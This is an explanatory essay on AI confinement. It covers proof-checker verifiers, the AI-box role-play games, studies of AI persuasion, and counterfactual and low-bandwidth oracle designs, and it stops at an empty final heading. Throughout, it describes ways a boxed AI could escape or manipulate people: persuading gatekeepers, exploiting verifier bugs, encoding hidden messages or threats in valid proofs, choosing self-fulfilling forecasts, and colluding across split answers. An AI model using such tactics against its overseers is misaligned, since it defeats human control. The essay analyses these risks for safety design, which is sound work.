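# Whether automated verifiers stop a confined AI from persuading its human gatekeeper

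## How a confined AI can still reach people

AI boxing, also called containment or confinement, is the practice of restricting an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few controlled outputs, such as text on a single screen. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) presents it as a way for researchers to run and test a system whose goals and abilities they do not yet understand, rather than as a lasting answer to the dangers of powerful AI. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, such as cutting the internet connection, stopping the system from rewriting the hardware's built-in software, and keeping it away from its own logs. But someone still has to look at the output, because a box that let nothing out would be safe but useless. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's remark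 that a truly leakproof system is impossible, "or at least pointless".

The gatekeeper is the person who decides whether to release a confined AI or let a given output through. Early writing on confining AI treated this person as the weak point, and in role-plays that began in 2002, people acting as the AI persuaded some gatekeepers to release it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, concluded that past some level of intelligence an untrusted AI should not hold two-way conversations, and that past a higher level even log files and performance figures need great care. They thought that restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from persuading someone to release it, but would also make it much less useful and much harder to study.

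An oracle AI is built only to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling one. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) explains that the design is attractive because the system influences the world only through its user. This is also a risk, because users act on what they read.

An obvious fix is to have software, such as a proof checker, judge the AI's answers instead of a person. Flattery or a promise to end poverty can't sway a proof checker. It is less clear whether automated checking removes the risk of persuasion or only shifts it to the people who read the answers afterwards.

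### A generator and a verifier

In the arrangement that replaces the human judge, an AI called the generator proposes candidate answers, proofs or programs, and an automatic procedure called the verifier accepts, rejects or scores each one. When the verifier's result alone decides which candidates survive, the arrangement is called a score-only pipeline. It suits problems where checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. Mathematics is the clearest example, since a computer can often verify a proof with far less work than it would need to produce one, as Sarma and Hay observe.

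Verifiers differ in how much they establish. A test suite checks a program's results on only some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. Leo de Moura, the chief architect of the proof language Lean, reported in *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI had converted the compression library zlib into Lean, passed the test suite, and then proved the code correct for every input.

Lean is a programming language in which people (or AIs) can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. The checking falls to a small program at its core, the kernel. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives about the smallest example there is:

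`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The theorem's name comes before the colon. Between the colon and `:=` is the formal statement, the exact claim that the computer checks, which here is 1 + 1 = 2. Everything after `:=` is the proof, here the single word `rfl`, which has Lean check that both sides compute to the same value. A serious proof may run to many thousands of lines, and nobody needs to read them to know that the statement holds, but somebody does need to read the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem. A claim that subtracts carelessly may therefore be true and proved, yet quite different from what its author meant.

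The same manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with a tool named comparator. People first write the statements in a file they trust, leaving the proofs blank, and the AI submits a second file with the proofs filled in. Comparator then checks that the statements in the two files match exactly, including every definition they use, and that the proofs rest only on permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs the proofs through several independently written kernels. None of these checks can detect a mistake in the trusted file itself.

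### Three jobs for a person

Suppose a laboratory sets a boxed AI to work on an open conjecture. One person has the authority to release the system, for example by connecting it to the internet. Another marks each proof right or wrong. A third reads the accepted proof, learns from it, and may spend the next two years building on it. In a small laboratory one person may do all three jobs, so the jobs are easy to confuse.

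A verifier automates the judging of the AI's output, but a person still has the power to release the AI and still hears about it through colleagues, reports and its record. A thousand correct proofs in a row make a fairly good case for trusting the AI that produced them, whatever its aims. Someone also still reads the output, because the purpose of running the AI was to give that reader something new.

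A human channel is any route by which the generator's output changes what a person believes or does. Placing a verifier in front of such a channel narrows it but does not close it. The widest part is often the write-up, the prose that presents a result to people in a paper, explanation, report or summary. Lean does not check that prose. A pipeline can therefore select results by score alone and still end with a person reading several pages of English that no machine has checked.

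### Persuasion, exploits and selection

The generator may get a bad answer through by persuading whoever judges it. This is the danger that the early writers on boxing had in mind, and it doesn't take a superintelligence. In a study with over 200 participants, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that persuasive explanations kept people's trust in wrong answers nearly as high as their trust in right ones. A verifier that reads no prose shuts persuasion out of the judging. (A verifier that is itself a language model is another matter.)

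A confined AI's answer can also get past an automated verifier without persuading anyone, if the checking program has a bug or the score measures the wrong thing. Getting a high score through such a flaw instead of doing the task is usually called reward hacking. Ordinary mathematical software has many flaws that could be exploited this way. Sarma and Hay give the example of a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas, which integrates xⁿ to xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1). The formula fails at n = −1, where the right answer is ln x.

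Lean's kernel is much harder to exploit, but it has failed too. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads eventually to 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of it, produced with AI assistance. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof passed the official kernel because of one bug and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated one. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug. They acknowledge in their release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), that a malicious program could have used the flaw to get any theorem accepted, even under comparator.

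No person seems to have believed the disproof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a cheeky demonstration for the launch of Kumar's company, and adds that anyone who reviewed the code could find the cheat. The post predicts that within a year a false proof of this kind will survive both human and AI scrutiny. That may be wrong, but an AI that is good at finding proofs will probably also be good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and AI has already helped find one. Three days before Kumar's stunt, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

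When several answers are true and acceptable, a confined AI can influence people by choosing the one whose consequences it prefers, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). A hostile AI might supply a valid proof that also encodes a threat, and the threat might frighten readers into giving the AI more influence, even though the proof checker was right to accept the proof. In a comment on the post, a user named jimrandomh described the general danger as correct information with all its "degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

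A confined AI can also reach people in subtler ways than by hiding a message. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes self-fulfilling predictions. When several different forecasts would each come true if the AI made them, an AI that only makes predictions in effect chooses the outcome. For example, if depositors act on the AI's forecast that a bank will fail by Friday, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the AI had forecast that the bank would survive, they would have left their money there and it would have survived. A verifier that scores forecasts against events would rate either forecast as fully accurate.

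### Counting the choice that remains

The generator can choose among the outputs that the verifier would treat alike. If there are N such outputs, this remaining choice is log₂ N bits, the number of yes-or-no decisions needed to single out one of them.

Suppose a generator can submit any one of 1,024 candidates. Without a verifier, it has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of choice. Now suppose a verifier accepts only candidates with the top score, and 16 candidates tie for it. The generator must submit one of those 16 for its output to survive, so it has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of choice left. If a fixed rule also breaks ties, such as taking the first candidate in alphabetical order, only one output can survive, and the generator has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of choice.

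The rule does this only if something enforces it. With 1,024 candidates, enforcement is easy because the operators can run the verifier on every one, find the 16, and take the first. With proofs of any length, there are far too many candidates to check, which is why a generator is needed in the first place. If the generator outputs the ninth of the 16 without revealing the others, that candidate still gets a top score, and nobody learns that the rule was broken. Christiano proposed an elaborate way to enforce this type of rule on an unwilling AI, but later added a note that the scheme does not work.

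Four bits is very little, but real outputs usually leave room for far more. Lean's kernel doesn't check comments in the code, so one 100-character comment, drawn from 26 letters and the space, gives the generator 100 × log₂ 27, or about 475 bits, without affecting whether the proof passes. Small amounts also add up, since four bits in each of a hundred independent rounds total 400 bits.

The number measures how much choice the generator has left, but it is a poor guide to how much harm that choice could do. Sixteen proofs that differ only in the name of a variable leave four bits of harmless choice, whereas the forecaster had a single bit and the fate of a bank depended on it. When the remaining choice is zero, the generator did not pick the answer, but the answer can still be harmful. Christiano grants that people could still be in trouble if a typical solution were dangerous, for instance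 if almost every cure for cancer also happened to wipe out humanity.

How far a verifier protects the people behind it depends on what the machine checks, what still reaches people, and how much choice the generator keeps. Tau Ceti, a project described on Lean's website, is an example. People direct it through roadmaps, AI contributors write and review a growing library of formal mathematics, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. Mathematicians receive the library itself, including its definitions, names and particular versions of each theorem, and an AI chose most of those within the limits of the roadmap.

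## The AI-box role-plays and what they show about persuasion

Nearly a decade before the first AI-box role-play, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that confinement would fail. Eric Drexler, best known for writing about nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. If a master pondered a message for one minute, the prisoner would have almost two years to compose the next. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually give "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

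In Vinge's version of the argument, the masters follow their prisoner's advice because it looks useful, and the consequences free the prisoner, who never has to ask for release. In the better-known version, the AI asks to be let out and persuades the gatekeeper to agree.

That version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By 2002 he had heard many people say that a sealed computer with a single text channel would be safe, since nobody would open it until the AI had proved itself friendly. He answered that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human intelligence, would make them want to open it. They replied that they could always say no. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself and to pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed to get out. If a human could persuade someone who felt certain of refusing, a more intelligent AI presumably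 could too.

### The rules

A game lasts at least two hours and takes place in a private text chat between one AI player and one gatekeeper. The AI player may lie, flatter and make threats within the story, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, and may step out of character, but has to keep talking. To win, the AI player must get the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. Afterwards the players announce the result and, unless both agree otherwise, reveal nothing else. Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after the first two games, in which the players had agreed only to the secrecy and the two-hour minimum.

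The rules also exclude every kind of verifier. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players must then assume that the cure is real. The gatekeeper can't later report that it killed the patients, because the AI player supplies the results of all tests, including any inspection of the AI's source code. This is reasonable in a game about willpower, but it leaves the gatekeeper with only judgment to rely on.

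Vinge's kind of escape doesn't count as a win either. If the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint for a nanotechnology factory, which a real AI could obviously use to get loose, the AI is still in the box under the rules. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a third party would read the chat and award victory for such a Trojan horse, but he left it to others to try.

One later game shows how much this leaves out. The AI player lost because the gatekeeper stalled like a bureaucrat for two hours and twenty minutes and never released the AI. By then the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and to round-the-clock video from people's phones. It had also designed nanobots, which the gatekeeper's side released into the atmosphere after the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers verified them.

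### Wins and losses

The best-documented games are Yudkowsky's, those that the LessWrong user Tuxedage played in 2013, and a more recent one that another user, datawitch, played against a housemate named Ra.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
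| Yudkowsky, later | Three unnamed people | Thousands of dollars | One release, two refusals |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | SoundLogic | Not recorded | Released |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if released | Refused |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 if released | Refused |
| Ra | datawitch | None | Released |

The games often needed more than two hours. The AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper will listen, and the game with McFadzean took about four hours. Yudkowsky stopped playing after the two defeats, saying he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

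Tuxedage first played as the AI in January 2013 and lost. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* then reported two victories, one as the AI against SoundLogic and one as a gatekeeper who kept another player's AI in the box. After the two refusals in the table, Tuxedage won more games and finished with three wins and three losses, though it is unclear whether that tally includes the win as gatekeeper. Despite these wins, Tuxedage advised readers that gatekeepers should win by default and called exceptions a statistical anomaly.

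Two gatekeepers refused to let Tuxedage out. Before the games, Alexei gave the AI player a 2% chance of winning and the anonymous gatekeeper gave less than 1%, while Tuxedage predicted 90% and 85%. The gatekeepers' forecasts were closer, but both came away shaken and said Tuxedage would probably beat an average person, with chances of 80% and 90%. Alexei thought he would have lost without a rule change he had requested. Normally the AI player decides what is true in the story, but in this game the gatekeeper did. If the AI said that thousands would die each day it stayed locked up, Alexei could answer that nobody was dying in this world. This was only one game, and the anonymous gatekeeper held out without that power, but Alexei evidently valued having a source of facts that the AI didn't control.

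The gatekeepers who gave in describe social strain and a temporary wish to release the AI, rather than losing an argument. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch at first dismissed Ra's challenge because defeat seemed impossible. The game lasted about four hours and felt like "a social marathon". When asked later whether releasing Tuxedage still seemed right, SoundLogic said no, and described going through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. The release had no lasting consequences in the game, but a real gatekeeper who regretted it the next morning would be too late to undo it.

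### How far the evidence goes

People kept saying that nothing even a transhuman AI could say would move them against their will, and Yudkowsky (2002), in the mailing-list message *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, wrote that the games were meant to show that they were wrong. That claim is narrow, and a single sincere release is strong evidence against it. datawitch adds that the AI player is heavily handicapped, being no superintelligence and having only a few hours, whereas a real gatekeeper would have to hold out indefinitely as a full-time job. This seems right. If ordinary people can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper in an evening, resolve alone is a poor safeguard against something much better at persuasion.

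We can't estimate from these games how often an AI would persuade its gatekeeper. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His policy was to play only people who recommended boxing and couldn't imagine a transhuman AI persuading them. Tuxedage picked opponents by how much they would pay. No one keeps a full record of the games, either. One reader of datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and suspected that others who win "predictably" don't bother to report it either. But people do notice when the AI player wins. For example, a forum thread called *The AI Box Experiment* cites another player's reported success in 2002 as further proof of how hard it is to contain a persuasive human.

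The role-plays are harder to judge because transcripts are often kept secret. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that people who read one would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and go on believing they were safe. One reader's reaction to a later game supports his concern. After *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) described what happened in that game, the reader replied that anyone worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what the gatekeeper did. We can't tell from that reply whether a different approach would have worked on the reader.

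But the secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a more ordinary explanation. A gatekeeper who worries about AI might let the AI out because a reported escape would make other people worry too, which would be a good reason to lose a game but not to release a real AI. Yudkowsky has said that he used no special trick, but outsiders can't check this. Other people read the logs of some of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. That makes it unlikely that those games were invented, but it doesn't show whether the gatekeeper's reasons would apply to a real AI. A reader of datawitch's post proposed a sensible compromise, that a trusted person read the log and publish only the answers to a few questions of this kind.

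A gatekeeper in a role-play also knows that nobody will die, which may weaken the motivation to refuse. In July 2002 Hal Finney, an early participant in the discussion, asked what consequences the gatekeepers had imagined would follow if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. Yudkowsky found this very interesting and promised to suggest questioning gatekeepers in public before the next game. The games played for money give a rough indication of how much motivation matters. In the five games in the table with hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake, the gatekeeper refused four times. The one who gave in later wrote of having set out to be indifferent to the stakes, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Five games are very few, though. Tuxedage also reported another win after raising the price to $3,000 plus $3,000 for a victory,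 but did not say what that gatekeeper had paid.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, raises a related objection. It points out that prison guards seldom let prisoners go voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are, and expresses doubt that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a real cell in a few hours. The comparison is fair for human persuaders, but a prison usually has other guards, supervisors and several locked doors between the prisoner and the street, while the game gives one person sole authority and forbids consulting anyone. Prisons may hold because persuading one guard is not enough to get out. If so, several people should share the decision to release a boxed AI, and Yudkowsky listed several committee versions of the game that would test this.

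Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom drew on the games in their 2012 paper on oracle AI, but the games provide no evidence about a gatekeeper who never converses with the AI. Every gatekeeper recorded as losing had agreed to talk. Yudkowsky's rules still allowed the simplest defence, which is to stop listening and answer "k" to every message, but Tuxedage banned it as contrary to the spirit of the experiment. Yudkowsky has also described a harder version, in which the gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any moment and has promised to do so at once. That leaves the AI perhaps one sentence, which is still more than a score-only pipeline would allow. He thought he would have a decent chance, but he had not tried it.

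### Persuasion by real systems

Researchers can now measure AI persuasion without relying on volunteers' secret games. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with skilled humans and reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a human persuader or one of several leading language models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

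The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had held a median of around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for cash bonuses of up to £1,000. Across the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. The debaters moved opinion 6.0 points less than the AI, and the canvassers, in the third experiment, 5.9 points less. Some debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI.

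In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and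 the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

Other experiments also suggest that the truth offers limited protection. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy than after the case against. A later correction did reverse the effect.

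### From an opinion to a release

Persuading someone to change an opinion or a donation is very different from persuading them to release a dangerous system. An average shift of 14 points can consist of many small changes among people who had no strong view, and it doesn't measure how often people do something they had firmly resolved not to do. The participants also had no reason to be on guard. They had no duty to refuse and no colleagues to answer to, and an unwise donation could cost them at most a pound. A gatekeeper, by contrast, would know from the start that the other party wants something.

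The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after most of the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new gift. This is less reassuring for AI confinement than for political campaigns, because a gatekeeper has to be persuaded only briefly to release an AI.

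In some ways, the experiments seem to understate how persuasive a boxed AI could be. A gatekeeper might talk with the same system every day for months, and the system could learn what moves that person. The models in the first three experiments were all told to use one strategy, piling up information, whereas AI players in the box games could use any strategy. On the other hand, long acquaintance can work against a persuader. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that language models were more persuasive than humans who were paid to persuade, but that people went along with the AI less over repeated interactions once it had proved unreliable. That defence depends on the AI getting caught in mistakes, so a gatekeeper would get no such warning from a boxed system whose every answer had passed a proof checker.

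Direct tests with a language model in the box are rare. One recreation of the role-play casts Claude as a confined superintelligence named Alex, but its instructions describe both players as subjects of a study of language models, so the gatekeeper is apparently a model too. A release in that game would be evidence of how well a model resists persuasion, which is useful if models are to serve as gatekeepers, but it would show little about people.

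The slowed-down AI is probably the most practical finding for anyone designing a box. Capping the length and speed of the AI's messages reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, and operators can impose such a cap without understanding the system's goals. The remaining effect was roughly ten points, about the same as that of coached championship debaters, so a gatekeeper reading short, slow messages would still face a very good persuader.

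Checking an AI's facts should make it much harder for the AI to talk people into a false conspiracy theory, because most of the true evidence is against the theory. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as inaccurate ones, and an AI could cite many true facts in favor of its release, such as the number of people who will die this year of diseases it might help to cure.

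## Oracle designs scored by a machine and read by people

Checking facts can't stop an AI from citing true facts in its own favor, so some designers have tried to remove its incentive to do so. In their best-known design, a machine scores the oracle's answers, and people read an answer only when the oracle can get no reward for it. Under some demanding assumptions, this prevents deliberate persuasion, but a forecast can still change the world just because people believe it.

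### Narrow questions and short answers

In their 2012 paper on oracle AI, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the quickest route to power for a confined AI was social engineering, which means manipulating people to get what one wants. To reduce this risk, they advised operators to ask narrow questions and limit how much the oracle can say. The answer to "What is the melting point of this alloy?" leaves far less room for manipulation than the answer to "How do we cure cancer?"

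They admitted that throttling doesn't prevent an oracle from steering people through the content of its answers. For example, a one-bit forecast could save or ruin a bank.

Operators want to both check and understand an answer, and the 2012 paper notes a tension between the two. A blueprint that specifies every component gives engineers plenty to check, but perhaps nobody can follow it as a whole. A two-page summary is easy to follow, but it omits most of what a checker needs, and the oracle decides what to omit.

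A second AI could translate the oracle's answers into plain language, but Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no security gain in this. The translator has to understand the answer and choose words for people, so it has the same opportunities to mislead them as the oracle does. Operators who trusted a second AI that much could ask it the original question instead. A much weaker translator might be easier to trust, but the oracle could also fool it more easily.

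### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and can give at least one answer that would eventually lead people to release it. Such an oracle will give that answer to any question unless something makes the answer worthless to it.

Their counterfactual oracle is meant to do that. Suppose the operators want to know F, a company's share price in three months.

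1. The oracle gives its answer, o, which nobody can see yet.
2. A random draw decides whether an erasure, E, happens. The probability is small, say 1%.
3. If E happens, nobody ever reads o. An automated system stores it, looks up F three months later from a source that the operators chose in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read o.

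People therefore read the answer only when the oracle has earned nothing from it and no longer can.

The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle gets its highest average score by giving the value it expects. One such rule is S = −(F − o)². If the price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, answering 15 scores −25 either way. Answering 10 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, which averages −50.

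Only erasures can earn the oracle anything, and in an erasure nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't influence F. The oracle does best by answering

o = 𝔼(F | E),

the value of F that it expects given that nobody ever reads the answer. A brilliant plea for release would gain nothing in the 99% of cases where people read it. In the other 1%, a program would compare the plea with a share price and score it badly. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a diagram of causes, in which the world where people read the answer has no influence on the reward. The design doesn't even need a reward. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that it also works for a system that simply predicts the next item in a sequence.

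In a counterfactual oracle, the machine scores only answers that people never read, so, unlike in a score-only pipeline, nothing filters the answers they do read. Readers are safe from deliberate manipulation if the oracle's motives turn out as the designers intend. Otherwise, they get whatever it wrote, at any length, since the operators can ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores.

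The operators also have to measure F when the answer is erased before they see it, because the quality of the answers they read depends on how well they score the erased ones. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work and the answer is erased, they must be ready to run the trial without the oracle's advice.

### A forecast that changes the profit

To show what such an oracle predicts, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies earn baseline profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the public sees it, investors and customers react, and a company earns

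profit = 0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × forecast.

For the company with a baseline of 6, a trained counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, which is what the company would earn if nobody read the forecast. But people read it, so the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but by this formula each published forecast still falls short by 30% of the baseline.

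Suppose the operators reward an oracle for forecasts that prove right after they are published. The oracle needs a forecast p that equals the profit that results from publishing it, so p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. The oracle announces 10.5, the company earns 10.5, and an automated scorer records a perfect forecast. Nobody has argued or said anything false, yet the company has earned 75% more than it would have if the oracle had stayed silent.

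Real people can also make a forecast come true. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants faced the same choice five times. After each round, they saw an AI's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. The AI's method of predicting never changed, but participants' behavior shifted toward its predictions, which raised its accuracy from 50.7% to 59.2%. An automated scorer would have recorded that rise as an improvement in the oracle.

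The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 also moved the profit, from 6 to 7.8, but the oracle didn't choose 6 for that effect. But its answer is out of date as soon as someone reads it. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that such an answer "describes the wrong world", because anyone who asks a question knows that they will read the reply. A forecast of 6 would indeed mislead an investor who wants to know next year's profit.

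For warnings, though, it is often more useful to ask what would happen if nobody read the prediction. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which lead people to prevent the predicted harm. If an oracle predicts that a dam will fail in March and engineers repair it in February, the forecast was wrong but very useful. An oracle scored on what happens after publication would lose points for that warning.

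### Choosing among self-fulfilling answers

The company with a baseline of 6 has only one self-fulfilling forecast, so an oracle that must be right after publication has no choice. Other questions, like the one about the bank, have several. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1 or 0.9, the startup's chance of success becomes the number announced. The same is true of 0.8, though precariously. All three answers are accurate, so the oracle has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of choice over the founder's future.

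An oracle scored on accuracy might use that choice to make its work easier. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, worry that it would favor whichever future is easiest to predict. Because life is fairly chaotic, they suggest, the most predictable worlds may be ones where everyone is dead or under an AI's control. In a milder case, an oracle might forecast that a company will be bankrupt by spring because that is much easier to get exactly right than next year's sales.

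Better scoring rules solve only part of this. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies forecasts that affect their own outcomes. For yes-or-no events, it develops rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-fulfilling one. Such a forecast is accurate once people have read it, but when several forecasts would be accurate, someone or something still has to choose among them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes removing the incentive to steer outcomes by making several predictors compete in a zero-sum contest, where one gains only what another loses.

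Heitzig would let the oracle influence people but give it no choice about how. The oracle reports a set of values determined by a fixed rule. It starts with the value that would result if it refused to answer. It adds the value that would result if people heard that first one, then those that would result if they acted on any part of the growing set, and continues until nothing new appears. In the company example, this gives 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on toward 10.5. If investors treat a range much as they would treat some number inside it, the oracle reports the range from 6 to 10.5.

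The rule leaves zero bits of choice if the oracle follows it honestly. But Heitzig takes the oracle's estimates of how people would react as given, and operators can't easily check what would have happened after an answer the oracle didn't give. A dishonest oracle could choose its answer by adjusting those estimates.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. The operators write a list of allowed answers and leave out any that could get the oracle released, so it can't escape through its answers even if escaping would serve its goal. The list may be just "yes" and "no". For longer answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

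Suppose the list names ten companies and the oracle must pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. It scores (10 − r)/9, where r is the rank of the company it picked, so the best performer scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If enough investors read the answer and buy whichever company it names, that company will do best. All ten answers then score 1, and the oracle has log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of choice over who gets rich. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle speaks. They write that the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

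The oracle must also try to maximize its reward on only one question at a time. If it tried to maximize its total reward over many questions, it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Splitting an answer between two oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the operators are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so each answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 harmless messages, but together they choose from 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and nobody has shown that all of those are harmless.

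Splitting an answer between two oracles is safe if the operators can verify the first half by itself. They can then reward the first oracle and shut it down before they run the second, so the first gains nothing from the complete answer. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit if people read it and released them.

Restricting every answer to yes or no doesn't remove the problem either. Any computer program is a string of bits, so a user can extract a program from the oracle by asking "Is the first bit 1?", then "Is the second bit 1?" and so on. A one-kilobyte program takes about 8,000 questions. Operators can forbid such questions, but several years of answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions also give the user many bits.

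Even one answer gives the oracle some power. A commenter in *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a forum discussion, pointed out that an all-knowing oracle with two possible answers would pick the one leading to the future it preferred. The commenter thought this would at most double the chance of something like the rise of another AI that shares its goals. More generally, the worst of N answers is at most N times as likely to cause a given disaster as one picked at random. Since k bits allow a choice among 2ᵏ answers, they can multiply the risk by at most 2ᵏ. If a random answer would cause the disaster one time in a billion, one bit of choice raises that to at most two in a billion, and 20 bits to at most about one in a thousand.

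This is a good argument for short lists, but only when a random answer from the list would be very safe. Operators may also want long lists. In July 2019 Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, and his post, *Contest*, gives the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund, which takes about 20 bits. The operators would fund the oracle's pick and another project drawn at random, and a year later they would reward the oracle if they judged its pick the better one. This puts a person back in charge of scoring, and the oracle earns as much for a project that merely impresses the judges as for a good one.

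One reader of the post saw a further danger. Suppose a hostile AI is about to arise, and one option on the list would stop it. The oracle may recommend a different option, because the hostile AI could then take over and give the oracle its maximum reward.

### The security of the scoring system

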